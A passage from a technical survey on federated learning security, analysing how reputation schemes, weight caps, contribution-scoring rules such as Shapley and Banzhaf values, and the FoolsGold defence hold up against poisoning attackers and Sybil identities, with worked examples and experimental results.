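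|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 4 | 2.9 | 8 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 4.4 | 16 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 10 | 6.6 | 32 | 0.06 |

Lowering $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.8 reduces the harm a build-up attacker does, but scoring errors then move honest clients' reputations more, and an attacker can rebuild its record in half the time. Faster forgetting doesn't help against random alternation, because the long-run reputation is $1-p$ for any $\gamma$.

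A server can also base a participant's weight mainly on its score in the current round and use reputation only as an adjustment. In Che and colleagues' formula, a participant whose current share of the credit is zero gets weight only if its reputation is above average. If all participants have built up the same record, an attacker whose harmful update earns no credit gets no weight. The scheme therefore depends heavily on the current score, which is a problem when that score doesn't reflect an update's harm.

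### Penalties larger than gains

Another remedy is to make reputation fall faster than it rises. Suppose a good score moves reputation a tenth of the way towards 1, while a bad score moves it $c$ tenths of the way towards 0. If a share $p$ of a participant's scores are bad, in random order, its long-run average reputation is

$$\bar r = \frac{1-p}{1-p+cp}$$

In the long run, the maximum harmful weight an attacker can get per 100 rounds falls from 25 when $c=1$ to 13 when $c=3$ and 6 when $c=10$. But the formula uses the share of rounds that the server *scores* as bad, and honest participants get bad scores too.

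| Participant | Bad scores | $c=1$ | $c=3$ | $c=10$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, typical data | 5% | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.66 |
| Attacker, harmful one round in ten | 10% | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Honest, small and noisy dataset | 20% | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Honest, rare disease | 40% | 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.13 |

With equal rates, all four participants stay above a threshold of 0.5. With $c=3$, the server excludes the rare-disease clinic and keeps the attacker. With $c=10$, it also excludes the attacker, but it loses the clinic with the small dataset as well. A harsh penalty is thus hardest on honest participants with unreliable scores, whose data may be the most useful for training the model.

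In *FLARE*, reputation rises by a fixed 0.05 after good behaviour, up to a maximum of 1, and falls by a fixed 0.15 after suspicious behaviour. The paper argues that this stops attackers from alternating between good behaviour and attacks, because an attack lowers reputation more than a good round raises it. However, three good rounds make up for one bad round. By this rule alone, an attacker who starts at 1 and attacks every fourth round drops to 0.85 and is back at 1 in time for the next attack. The attacker's harmful weight is 25 per 100 rounds, the same as for the best random attack on a moving average with equal rates.

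In *FLARE*'s main alternating test, 20 of 100 participants were attackers who behaved honestly in 70 per cent of rounds. Under the step rule, such an attacker loses only 0.01 in reputation per round on average if the server classifies every round correctly. The full system, which has several other defences, reached 87.0 per cent accuracy on small photographs and 92.5 per cent on handwritten digits, compared with 80.2 and 84.7 per cent without reputation decay. Removing the gradual reduction in weight for suspicious participants lowered accuracy further, to 76.1 and 80.6 per cent. The conversion from reputation to weight therefore seems to matter at least as much as the penalties.

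*Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* applies the harsher rate to anyone whose score for a task is below the average reputation. Even without attackers, some honest participants will usually fall below that average. The scheme also makes reputation change more slowly the more tasks a participant has completed. A reliable veteran therefore loses little reputation for an occasional error, but a veteran who starts attacking would also lose reputation slowly.

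Penalties can fall on honest participants whose own updates are fine. In *Fast, Private, and Protected* (2025), the server judges each round as a whole. If the model gets noticeably worse, the server multiplies the reputation of everyone who took part by a number below 1. After a successful round, it multiplies participants' reputations by a number slightly above 1. If the penalty halves reputation and each good round raises it by 5 per cent, an honest participant needs 15 good rounds to recover from one bad round shared with an attacker.

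*KeTS* (2025) goes further and never restores trust. It compares each update with the same participant's previous one, and sets trust to zero if the two point in opposing directions. In tests with 20 per cent attackers, this immediately caught those who began honestly and attacked later. It also caught attackers who switched to honest training, so a hospital might be excluded after repairing a faulty scanner. The paper acknowledges that an excluded participant may hold most of the examples of some class. An attacker can also avoid detection by attacking consistently from the start. Against participants who always reversed their updates, accuracy on clothing images was 30.0 per cent under the basic version of *KeTS* and 59.5 per cent under the median. An extended version, which also compares updates with the previous combined update, reached 73.2 per cent.

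A related problem appears in collaborative perception, where vehicles or robots share what their sensors detect. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) tested attackers who faked or removed a single object among many true reports. Increasing the penalty in an existing trust system caught more attackers but raised more false alarms about honest agents. Even at its harshest setting, that system caught fewer of the attackers who faked objects than the paper's own method did, and it raised more false alarms. A backdoor that affects only a few inputs is similarly hard to detect, because it barely changes a score averaged over all inputs.

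### Limiting weights and updates

A cap on aggregation weight limits the influence a participant can gain from a good record. In *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Learnable Aggregation Weights* (Parsa, Daghestani and colleagues, 2025), the server learns the weights along with the model. In each round it shifts weight towards participants whose gradients reduce the overall loss, keeps only the $s$ largest weights, and caps each at $t$. With a cap of 12.5 per cent, three attackers can hold at most 37.5 per cent of the weight, however good their records are. But if the server keeps eight of ten participants, that cap is the tightest possible and forces all eight weights to be equal, so none of the eight gains extra weight from a better record.

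Portnoy and colleagues' method for capping declared dataset sizes has the same trade-off. The more attackers the operator wants to tolerate, the lower the cap has to be, and the less the largest honest participants count. In a text-prediction test without attackers, their cap did about as well as full weighting by size, but how much is lost by capping depends on how unequal the participants are. If one hospital has done 60 units of useful work and nine others have done 10 each, a cap of 20 cuts the first hospital's share of the total weight from 40 to 18 per cent.

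The server can also apply a robust rule to the weighted updates. *FLARE* first clips every update to the median length, so an attacker with 10 per cent of the weight can move the model by at most a tenth of that length in one round. If attackers have built up the same reputation as the honest participants, a weighted median is the same as the ordinary median, which still needs an honest majority. *A Huber Loss Minimization Approach to Byzantine Robust Federated Learning* (2023) similarly requires attackers to be a small share of the participants and to hold a small share of the data. It also sets a tighter limit on deviation for participants with more data, since their honest updates should be less noisy. A server could do the same for participants with high reputations, but this would be unfair to those who are honest and have unusual data.

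A robust rule can stop a delayed attack without using reputation. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* tested a backdoor attack that began at round 0, 30 or 60 of 100. Three rules kept the attack's success rate between 9.6 and 9.8 per cent: Multi-Krum, a variant of it that first averages each update with its nearest neighbours, and the paper's reputation-based version of that variant. Adding reputation made almost no difference in this test.

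Delaying the attack did increase the share of honest updates that Multi-Krum discarded, from 7 to 26 per cent. The paper attributes this to attackers having more time to blend in, but a simpler explanation is that Multi-Krum discards seven of the 20 updates in every round, even before the attack starts. When all six attackers are active, it mostly discards their updates and one of the 14 honest ones (7 per cent). Before then, the seven can come from anyone, and honest participants lose about 35 per cent of theirs. The average for an attack that begins at round 60 is therefore about 24 per cent, close to the measured figure.

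If an alternating attacker gets past all these defences, a stored history may still help the server repair the model. *Never Too Late Tracing and Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* proposes looking for the rounds in which the model's response to a known poisoned example changed, and identifying the participants who were present in those rounds unusually often. The server then removes their harmful contributions from the finished model. The method requires at least one poisoned example and a server that has kept individual updates, which secure aggregation would prevent.

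## Splitting one participant into many identities

A party can gain from extra identities without sending any harmful updates. It can *split* its data, computation or updates among several identities, or *replicate* them by submitting the same thing under each identity. Whether the party gains depends on how the server turns contributions into weights and rewards.

### Dividing the same work

Suppose the server adds up the useful work $h$ that each identity has done, gives the identity a weight of $f(h)$, and then scales all the weights to add up to 1. Before scaling, a party that spreads its work evenly over $k$ identities has a total weight of

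$$k\,f\!\left(\frac{h}{k}\right)$$

If a participant splits its work equally among $k$ identities and weight is proportional to work, its total weight stays the same. If weight is the square root of work, the total is multiplied by $\sqrt{k}$, and if weight is the square of work, the total is divided by $k$. More generally, when an identity with no work has no weight, splitting never reduces the total if each further unit of work adds less weight than the last, and never increases it if each adds more.

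In the next table, five participants have each done 16 units of work, and one of them splits its work evenly among its identities. The figures are that participant's share of the total weight.

| Weight before scaling | One identity | Four identities | Sixteen identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Square root of work | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| Square of work | 20% | 6% | 2% |
| Work, up to a cap of 8 units | 20% | 33% | 33% |
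| Work plus a starting grant of 4 units | 20% | 29% | 50% |
| Average quality of work | 20% | 50% | 80% |

A starting grant is equivalent to a newcomer weight above zero, and a party with $k$ identities receives it $k$ times. Even at the low newcomer reputation of 0.05 used earlier, 200 new accounts together have as much weight as ten established participants.

Scoring by average quality gives the worst result, because splitting leaves each identity with the same average. In practice, an identity with less data sends a noisier update, which lowers its score a little. If the noise in the party's undivided update is half as long as the useful part, the update's cosine with the true direction is 0.89. With a quarter of the data, the noise doubles in length and the cosine falls to 0.71. Four such identities still have a total score of 2.8, more than three times the original.

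Squaring contributions penalises splitting, and Gauntlet squares scores before it divides up rewards. However, any rule that penalises splitting also rewards merging. With squaring, two hospitals with 16 units each have a combined weight of 512 if they take part separately and 1,024 if they register as one. Squaring also means that a clinic with a sixteenth of a hospital's work gets only 1/256 of the hospital's weight. Apart from mathematical oddities, proportional weighting is the only rule under which participants gain nothing by splitting or merging.

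Proportional weighting loses this property if the server sets negative scores to zero, which it must do before using them as weights. If one half of a party's data earns a score of +3 and the other half −2, a single identity holding both halves scores 1. If the party gives each half its own identity, the −2 becomes 0 and the other identity keeps its 3, so the party triples its weight.

Softmax also gives an identity with a total score of zero a weight of $e^0 = 1$ before normalization. If a party has a total score of 1 and the temperature is 1, splitting the score equally between two identities raises the party's weight from 2.7 to 3.3. At a temperature of 0.1, the same split lowers it from 22,026 to 297. Even then, the party could double its weight by keeping its score on one identity and registering another 22,026 with scores of zero.

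### Submitting the same work again

These calculations assume that the server counts each unit of work once. If the party in the table submits all 16 units under each of four names, it gets half the total weight under every rule that depends only on an identity's work, including the square. Its combined weight is $k\,f(h)$, so the shape of $f$ no longer matters.

Splitting can also raise a participant's total Shapley value, even though the Shapley value gives credit only for what a participant adds to others. Suppose two participants own identical data, and any group that includes at least one of them has a value of 1. Whoever joins first gets the credit, so each has a Shapley value of 1/2. If one of them registers a clone, each of the three identities gets 1/3, so the participant with the clone gets 2/3 in total. With nine clones, it gets 10/11.

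Han, Wooldridge and colleagues (2020), in *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games*, prove a general version. They make two assumptions:

- The game is *submodular*, meaning that returns diminish. A participant adds no more to a group than it would add to any smaller group contained in it.
- A copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy.

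Under these conditions, a party's total Shapley value never falls as it adds clones, and it approaches $v(\{i\})$, the value of the party's data on its own. Cloning can raise the total because only the first copy to join a group adds value, and with more copies, the first one tends to join earlier, when fewer other participants have supplied similar data.

Han and colleagues compare this with the *Banzhaf value*, an older measure of voting power that gives every group the same weight:

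$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\sum_{S \not\ni i}\big[v(S+i)-v(S)\big]$$

In one of their examples, a participant adds 3 to an empty group, 2 on average to a group of one, and 1 to a group of two. The table extends their calculation to more clones.

| Clones added | Shapley value, total | Banzhaf value, total | Leave-one-out, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.33 | 2.00 | 0 |
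| 2 | 2.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| 9 | 2.82 | 0.04 | 0 |

Under the Banzhaf value, a participant's total credit stays the same after the first clone and falls towards zero as more are added. Under leave-one-out, the total drops to zero with the first clone, because removing any single copy doesn't reduce the model's performance.

Under the Shapley value, participants gain from cloning themselves if their data is easy to replace, and lose if it complements everyone else's. In the earlier three-person project, C contributed little alone but a lot in combination with A or B. A clone would lower C's Shapley value from 30 to 25, because it would make C more likely to arrive early, when C is least useful. A's work has diminishing returns because it mostly duplicates B's, so a clone would raise A's value from 35 to 41.7.

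Leave-one-out avoids rewarding clones, but it also gives nothing to honest participants who hold the same data, like the two similar hospitals earlier. If every participant registers a clone, everyone's score is zero and the server can't use the scores to distinguish between participants. An attacker who can copy a rival's update could also reduce the rival's score to zero by submitting a single copy.

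### Totals and shares

The Banzhaf value's resistance to cloning is also limited, because the theorem covers a party's total score, not its share of all scores. In the two-owner example, each owner starts with a Banzhaf value of 1/2. After one owner adds a clone, all three identities have 1/4, so the cloner's total stays at 1/2 while the honest owner's score halves. If the server scales the scores to add up to 1, the cloner has 2/3, the same as under the Shapley value.

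Splitting increases a participant's total share under any rule that gives identical participants equal positive scores and then divides a fixed amount in proportion to those scores. Aggregation weights and fixed reward budgets always involve such a division. An operator could avoid the problem for payments by paying the unscaled Banzhaf values and keeping the rest of the budget, but aggregation weights must sum to one.

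The effect on shares depends on how much participants' data overlaps. If the honest participants' data doesn't overlap with the cloner's, their Banzhaf values stay the same while the cloner's total falls, so its share falls. Han and colleagues measured shares on forest-cover data and two image datasets, with three to five honest participants. The cloner's share rose under the Shapley value in every setting. The Banzhaf value resisted cloning, and so did their *Robust Shapley value*, which reduces the credit for what a participant adds to small groups. Leave-one-out scores varied a lot because of randomness in training.

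A cloner might add noise to its copies so that they don't look identical, which may help it avoid detection but doesn't make the copies much more valuable. Han and colleagues show that if each altered copy adds at most $\epsilon$ to a group that already has another copy, and is worth the same as the original to every other group, the noise increases the total payoff from $k$ clones by at most $(k+1)\epsilon$.

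The assumption that copies add nothing is doubtful in federated learning. Ohrimenko, Tople and Tschiatschek (2019), in *Collaborative Machine Learning Markets with Data-Replication-Robust Payments*, tested it by training a single model on pooled data from ten parties, each with 1,000 images of one handwritten digit. Adding up to 50 copies of one party's images reduced overall accuracy only slightly. But if a server instead averages ten equally weighted updates and one party adds 50 copies of its own, that party's update makes up 85 per cent of the average. Any score based on the averaged model then reflects this shift as well as the value of the data.

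### Charging every copy for the model

Ohrimenko and colleagues' main proposal keeps the Shapley value but makes clones pay. In their market, anyone who contributes data also has to buy the resulting model, and the price is the improvement over what the buyer could achieve with its own data. If $G$ is accuracy on an agreed task, party $i$ pays

$$a_i = G(\text{everyone's data}) - G(i\text{'s data})$$

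The market then divides the sum of these payments in proportion to Shapley values. A clone therefore increases its owner's costs as well as its income. The Shapley values use a special definition of a group's value, which adds the improvement that each member receives to the accuracy of the group's model:

$$v(S) = G(S) + \sum_{j \in S}\big[G(S) - G(j)\big]$$

To test this, Ohrimenko and colleagues set a task of recognising the digits 0, 2 and 8. They gave an honest party images of 0 and 8, gave a second party images of 2 and 8, and had the second party create as many as four clones of itself. When they measured a group's value by accuracy alone, the combined Shapley value of the second party and its clones rose with each clone. With the new definition, their combined value stayed equal to the honest party's.

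An idealised version of the experiment reproduces this result and lets us calculate the payments. Suppose each party alone recognises two of the three digits perfectly, for an accuracy of 2/3, and together they reach an accuracy of 1. Each identity then pays 1/3 for the model.

| Cloner's identities | Share by accuracy alone | Share by the new definition | Income | Payments | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
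| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 56% | 50% | 0.50 | 0.67 | −0.17 |
| 5 | 61% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.67 | −0.67 |

The cloner gets back only half of what each clone pays, and the honest party gets the other half.

Ohrimenko and colleagues (2019) prove that a participant never gains by registering a clone, provided that duplicated data leaves the model unchanged, more data never reduces accuracy, and data becomes more useful as others contribute more. The last condition is the opposite of diminishing returns, which two of the three researchers, in later work with Han on the submodular case, describe as often a good model of accuracy. Ohrimenko and colleagues note that the condition is sufficient but not necessary. The digit example supports this, since a party's data raises accuracy by 2/3 on its own but only by 1/3 after the other party has joined.

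However, the scheme can fail when returns diminish and a party has nothing to gain from the model. Suppose two hospitals have identical data that is enough for a perfect model, and a clinic can reach an accuracy of only 0.5 on its own. The clinic pays 0.5 and the hospitals pay nothing. All three have the same Shapley value, so each hospital receives 0.167. If one hospital registers a clone, which also pays nothing, that hospital's income rises to 0.222 and the other's falls to 0.111. The payments protect against cloning only when the cloner has to pay again for something it needs only once.

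They are also designed for parties who want to make money. An attacker who wants influence over the model might be willing to pay for a few clones.

### Identities that vouch for each other

Sybils have another advantage when reputation depends on what participants say about each other. Most of the theory comes from peer-to-peer networks, where members do work such as sharing files and decide whom to help based partly on other members' reports.

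Cheng and Friedman (2005) showed that no *symmetric* reputation system can be Sybil-proof. A symmetric system calculates one reputation for each member from the pattern of reports alone. An attacker can build a copy of the entire network out of Sybils, and the Sybil that copies the most trusted member gets the same reputation. They also gave conditions under which *asymmetric* systems, which calculate reputation from the viewpoint of a particular member, are safe. One example is *maximum flow*, which treats reports as pipes and limits a member's reputation to the amount that can flow between it and the member judging it.

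They call a reputation system safe if no Sybil can get a better reputation than the attacker could have had without Sybils. Seuken and Parkes (2011), in *On the Sybil-Proofness of Accounting Mechanisms*, point out that this isn't enough when Sybils can spend reputation. Suppose Alice trusts Bob because he has done 10 units of work for her. Bob invents five Sybils and reports that each did 10 units of work for him. Under maximum flow, each Sybil has a reputation of 10 with Alice, no higher than Bob's, but together they can ask her for five times as much work as Bob could alone.

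Seuken and Parkes set out to show that this problem is unavoidable. Their theorem applies to systems in which work is private, nobody can verify reports, and four conditions hold:

- Members with no connections don't affect anyone's score.
- Scores don't depend on members' names.
- A favourable report from one member can raise a stranger's score above the default.
- A member can't improve its own score by making false reports.

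Seuken and Parkes argue that Alice can't distinguish a stranger who really worked for Bob from a Sybil that he says worked for him. If Bob's honest report would persuade her to help the stranger, she will also help the Sybil when he lies. They conclude that Bob can get this help without doing any work in return, which they call a *strongly beneficial* attack. The term also covers attacks in which the ratio of work received to work done has no upper limit.

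Stannat, Ileri and colleagues (2021), in *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems*, found a gap in this proof. The work Bob did earlier to gain Alice's trust counts as part of the attack. A single Sybil therefore brings him a limited return for a nonzero amount of work, so the attack isn't strongly beneficial. Seuken and Parkes agreed. Stannat and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding the condition that a second Sybil with the same kind of report doesn't reduce the first one's score. Bob can then add Sybils indefinitely without doing any more work for Alice.

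A later version of the theorem, in Seuken and Parkes's *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust* (2014), doesn't have this gap. It counts Bob's initial work as a cost and distinguishes two kinds of *transitive trust*, or trust passed through a recommendation. Under the strong kind, Bob can earn enough trust for Alice to help any number of people he recommends. This always allows strongly beneficial attacks if the conditions on unconnected members, names and false reports still hold. Under the weak kind, he only needs to be able to pass trust to one person, and a system can prevent strongly beneficial attacks by using up Bob's credit as a recommender each time Alice helps someone on his recommendation. Bob can still get some extra work through a Sybil, because his own score stays the same.

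Alice could close this remaining loophole by also deducting the work from Bob's score. But he would then have a reason not to report real work by others, since each recommendation could lower his score. Seuken and Parkes show that a system with even weak transitive trust must either allow some gain from Sybils or give members a reason to misreport. Ignoring all recommendations avoids both problems, but newcomers then can't benefit from work they did for somebody else.

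### Bounding the gain

Even if a system can't prevent all gain from Sybils, it can limit it. Stannat and colleagues give conditions that keep the total gain finite, however many Sybils an attacker adds. The main conditions are that Sybils side by side have no more reputation in total than a single one would, and that reputation shrinks along a chain of Sybils. In the example, Bob's five Sybils would have to share a reputation of 10. The same rule applies to five real people who worked for Bob, so honest members get less credit than they deserve.

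Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, turn these ideas into a working system. They call a system *Sybil tolerant* if the reputation an attacker gains from Sybils is at most a constant $c$ times the reputation it earned through real work, no matter how many Sybils it adds. MeritRank can calculate reputation from random walks that start at a trusted member and follow favourable reports. Members that the walks reach more often have higher reputations.

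At each step, the walk ends with a probability of $\alpha$. Suppose the attacker directs every walk that reaches it into a network of Sybils and never lets one out again. The walk makes on average at most

$$(1-\alpha) + (1-\alpha)^2 + \dots = \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}$$

further visits, regardless of how many Sybils there are or how the attacker connects them. With $\alpha = 0.4$, the value in most of the experiments, Sybils can add at most 1.5 times the attacker's own reputation. A higher $\alpha$ lowers this limit but gives less credit to honest members who are several steps from the starting point.

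A second parameter, $\beta$, reduces a participant's reputation if most of the walks reach them through the same intermediary. The walks usually reach Sybils through the attacker, so $\beta = 0.5$ would halve the limit to 0.75. It would also halve the reputation of an honest newcomer whom only one established member knows.

Nasrulin and colleagues tested MeritRank on three years of posts, likes and votes from the forum of MakerDAO, an organisation that runs a cryptocurrency. The data covered 2,057 people, and the attacker was one of the ten with the highest reputations. Both parameters limited the attacker's gain, and random walks worked better than maximum flow. A third parameter, which made old contributions count for less, increased the gain because it gave recent reports more weight and the attacker could create new Sybils with new reports every week. Discounting old contributions can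 therefore make a system more vulnerable to an attacker who keeps adding identities, even though it can help against one with a single identity and a good record.

They also conjecture that no reputation system can be Sybil resistant, free of trusted parties and suitable for every kind of contribution at the same time. A federated learning system in which the server scores updates relies on the server as a trusted party.

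This is also why the impossibility theorems don't apply to such a server. Those theorems cover private work that nobody can check and that members learn about through each other's reports. A server that tests an update on its own held-out data doesn't need anyone's report, so Sybils gain nothing by vouching for each other. The server can still over-reward splitting and replication, but its formulas cause this, and the operator can at least calculate the effect in advance.

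Some federated schemes are in between. In RFFL, Sybils that send similar updates raise each other's scores without making any explicit report. Everybody-Else relies on participants' reports that the server can't check. In OpenCLAW-Nexus, Sybils could vote for each other's updates, but others could repeat the tests behind the votes.

### A reward based on the combined update

Onobhayedo and Oamen (2025), in *Trustless Federated Learning at Edge-Scale*, propose a reward that they claim is immune to splitting. Their design, which they haven't implemented, uses secure aggregation and measures novelty on the combined update. The system stores directions in which the model has already moved and divides each combined update $g$ into a part $g_\parallel$ along those directions and a part $g_\perp$ at right angles to them. The novelty reward depends on $\|g_\perp\|/\|g\|$.

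Their Theorem 4 states that a party who divides an update among $n$ identities gets the same total novelty reward as with one identity. The reasoning is that the parts still add up to $g$, so the measured novelty is the same. This is correct for the novelty of the combined update, but the system also has to divide the reward among identities. In the appendix, Onobhayedo and Oamen do this according to the length of each identity's update:

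$$r_i = r_{\text{base}} + r_{\text{novelty}}\,\frac{\|g_i\|}{\|g\|}$$

When a party splits its update among identities, the lengths of the parts can add up to more than the length of the original update. Suppose the update is (1, 0). The party could give one identity (0.5, 0.87) and another (0.5, −0.87). These add up to (1, 0), but each has a length of 1, the most the design allows, so the party gets twice the novelty reward. With $n$ identities, it can get $n$ times the reward in the same way.

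Onobhayedo and Oamen mention this inequality in their proof, but in the next step they compare the two strategies as if the novelty rewards were equal, which drops the extra term. A party with no data could have one identity send (0, 1) and another send (0, −1). The two cancel out in the combined update, but each identity still earns a novelty reward.

Splitting therefore increases the total reward. If the system pays by the formula, it pays out more than it planned, and if it scales the payments to fit a fixed pool, the extra money comes from honest participants. For example, if nine others each send an update of length 1, the party's share of the pool is 10 per cent with one identity and 18 per cent with two.

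The proof also treats the party's update as the entire combined update, which leaves out everyone else. Secure aggregation hides the individual update lengths that the system's formula needs. If the system divided the novelty reward equally instead, a party with 100 identities alongside nine honest participants would get 92 per cent of it. The rest of the argument relies on the cost of registering, which is a stake of \$10 per identity against a base reward of \$0.01 per round. The proof counts this stake as money spent, although it appears to be refundable.

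A different formula would conserve the rewards. If the system could see individual updates, it could pay each identity according to how far its update moves the model in the combined direction:

$$r_i = r_{\text{novelty}}\,\frac{g_i \cdot g}{\|g\|^2}$$

These payments always add up to $r_{\text{novelty}}$, and dividing an update among several identities doesn't change the party's total. But some payments can be negative, and the system would have to collect that money from the identities that owe it. If it paid those identities zero instead, a party could again profit by splitting an update into a part with a positive payment and a part with a negative one. The formula also wouldn't stop replication, since a second copy of a useful update would earn as much as the first.

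## Detecting Sybils by the similarity of their update histories

In 2018, Fung and colleagues proposed *FoolsGold*, a defence that reduces the weight of any participant whose updates closely resemble another's. They argue that Sybils with a common goal send updates that are more alike than those of honest participants, who each have their own data. FoolsGold needs no held-out data and no estimate of the number of attackers, but the server has to see individual updates, which rules out secure aggregation.

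### How FoolsGold sets the weights

In each round, the server goes through these steps:

1. It adds up all the updates that each participant has sent so far, $H_i = \sum_t \Delta_{i,t}$.
2. It calculates the cosine similarity $c_{ij}$ between every two of these histories. In a neural network it uses only the output layer, and it gives more weight to the parameters that most affect the model's predictions.
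3. It finds each participant's highest similarity to anyone else, $v_i = \max_j c_{ij}$.
4. It *pardons* participants who happen to resemble a Sybil. Whenever $v_j > v_i$, it multiplies $c_{ij}$ by $v_i/v_j$.
5. It gives each participant a score of $\alpha_i = 1 - \max_j c_{ij}$, using the reduced similarities.
6. It divides all the scores by the largest one, so that at least one participant has a score of 1.
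7. It pushes the scores towards 0 or 1 with a logit function, and cuts off anything outside that range:

$$\alpha_i \leftarrow \kappa\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_i}{1-\alpha_i} + 0.5\right)$$

8. It multiplies each participant's current update by $\alpha_i$ and adds the results to the model.

With $\kappa = 1$, the value in the experiments, the logit turns scores below 0.38 into 0 and scores above 0.62 into 1.

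Suppose there are two honest participants, A and B, and two Sybils. The model has three parameters, and the server counts them equally.

| Participant | History | Highest similarity | After pardoning | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (−4, 0, 3) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | (3, 0, 4) | 0.6 | 0.375 | 0.625 | 1 |
| Sybil 1 | (5, 0, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Sybil 2 | (4.8, 1.4, 0) | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0 |

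B has a similarity of 0.6 to Sybil 1, but Sybil 1 is even more similar to Sybil 2 (0.96), so the server pardons B by multiplying its similarity by 0.6/0.96. Without pardoning, B's weight would be only 0.09. Without the logit, each Sybil would keep a weight of 0.04, and 41 such Sybils would outweigh A and B together.

The rescaling in step 6 changes nothing here, because A already has a score of 1. But if every participant's highest similarity is 0.9, all the scores are 0.1, and rescaling raises them all to 1. FoolsGold therefore penalises participants only if their highest similarity is greater than that of the least similar participant.

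Summing each client's updates over many rounds makes Sybils easier to detect when their updates are noisy. Suppose two Sybils send the same harmful update of length 1 every round, and each adds its own random noise of length 3. In a single round, their similarity is only about 0.1. After 100 rounds, the common part of each history has length 100 and the noise has length about 30, so the similarity is about 0.92.

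This history doesn't record whether a participant's updates were any good, so it doesn't work like a reputation. A new identity can have full weight immediately and loses it only if its history turns out to resemble another's. The sum also never discounts old updates, which helps attackers who behave honestly before they attack. Suppose two Sybils spend 100 rounds sending honest updates in unrelated directions, then both switch to the same harmful update, with all updates the same length. If another participant has a score near 1, the Sybils keep full weight for about 78 harmful rounds and reach zero weight only after about 128.

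### What the experiments found

In the main digit test, two Sybils among ten honest participants made the undefended model misread 96.2 per cent of ones as sevens, compared with 35.9 per cent for a single attacker. Accuracy on the other nine digits fell only slightly, from 90.2 per cent without an attack to 88.8 per cent with both Sybils. Scoring each update on 10,000 held-out images did not help. With five Sybils present, every participant scored below zero except the honest one who held the images of ones, because an update trained on one digit tends to make the model worse on the rest.

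Fung and colleagues then increased the number of Sybils from zero to nine and compared FoolsGold with Multi-Krum. They gave Multi-Krum the exact number of Sybils, but it still failed once more than a third of the participants were Sybils. The honest participants' updates varied more than the Sybils' updates, so Multi-Krum discarded the honest ones. FoolsGold still worked with nine Sybils. A later version of the study, *The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings* (2020), added the median and the trimmed mean to the comparison, and both also failed as the number of Sybils grew.

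In the largest test, 990 Sybils joined the ten honest participants, and their attack succeeded 0.2 per cent of the time. The logit was essential to this result, as the last row of the next table shows. In each row, the first figure is for the full method and the second is for the method without that row's component.

| Component removed | Test | Attack success | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | Five Sybils, digits, one example per update | 0.3% → 35.3% | 13.6% → 17.8% |
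| Pardoning | Sybils labelling network attacks as normal traffic | 0.6% → 0% | 4.1% → 19.8% |
| Logit | 990 Sybils, digits | 0.2% → 92.9% | 15.6% → 47.3% |

Removing the pardoning step stopped the attack completely, but it also blocked updates from the honest participant that held the normal traffic, and the model then misclassified 99.9 per cent of that traffic.

Most of the other experiments ran without the history and without giving extra weight to influential parameters, so the server compared only the current round's updates. That was evidently enough when Sybils trained on the same mislabelled data in reasonably large batches, but most of the published results therefore don't test the method's use of past updates.

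The main test also suits FoolsGold unusually well, because each participant holds examples of only one digit, which makes their data almost as different as possible. Fung and colleagues therefore varied how much the participants' data overlapped, until everyone had the same mix of classes. The attack succeeded at most about 1 per cent of the time. They explain that honest updates still differed because each participant trained on random batches. However, these results measure how well the server stopped the attack, not how much weight honest participants lost. A long history would also average out much of the randomness that made honest participants' updates differ.

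### Lone attackers and dissimilar Sybils

FoolsGold can't detect a lone attacker, because it has no accomplices sending similar updates. Fung and colleagues suggest adding a rule that handles small numbers of attackers, such as Multi-Krum. They tested this with five Sybils and a separate lone attacker at the same time. FoolsGold alone held the Sybils' success rate to 0.1 per cent, but the lone attacker reduced accuracy to 69.9 per cent. With Multi-Krum alone, set to remove one update, the Sybils succeeded 98.2 per cent of the time. Together, the two methods reached an accuracy of 91.6 per cent and kept the Sybils' success rate at 0.2 per cent.

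Sybils who know about the defence can try to hide their similarity, for example by adding different disturbances to their updates that cancel out when the server combines them. This worked when the server compared all the output parameters equally. It failed when the server compared only the most influential tenth, because disturbing those parameters would weaken the attack. Comparing only the top hundredth made honest participants look like colluders and reduced accuracy.

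The Sybils can also track how similar their own histories are and hold back harmful updates until the similarity is low. This can defeat FoolsGold, but each Sybil then has less influence. In one digit-recognition test, the attacker needed at least ten very cautious Sybils for every honest participant who held the targeted digit, whereas under plain averaging the Sybils only have to outnumber those participants. The attack is also harder to plan because the attacker doesn't know how many such participants there are. However, needing more Sybils is only an obstacle if they take money or effort to create.

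Fung and colleagues describe FoolsGold as a defence against Sybils that train on the same data, try to cause a particular error and stay in the system. Sybils that leave and return under new names start with empty histories. FoolsGold also doesn't limit the magnitude of an update, so the server needs a separate defence against participants who scale theirs up.

### Two opposite readings of similarity

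FoolsGold treats similarity as evidence that participants are Sybils, whereas Krum and the median treat it as evidence that they are honest. The earlier toy model shows how much this difference matters. Five honest participants sent (5, 0), (4, 3), (4, −3), (3, 4) and (3, −4), and every Sybil sent (−40, 30). If these are the participants' whole histories, we get the following results.

| Rule | One Sybil | Two Sybils | Six Sybils |
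|---|---|---|---|
| Median | (3.5, 1.5) | (3, 3) | (−40, 30) |
| Krum | (5, 0) | (5, 0) | (−40, 30) |
| FoolsGold | (−40, 30) | (5, 0) | (5, 0) |

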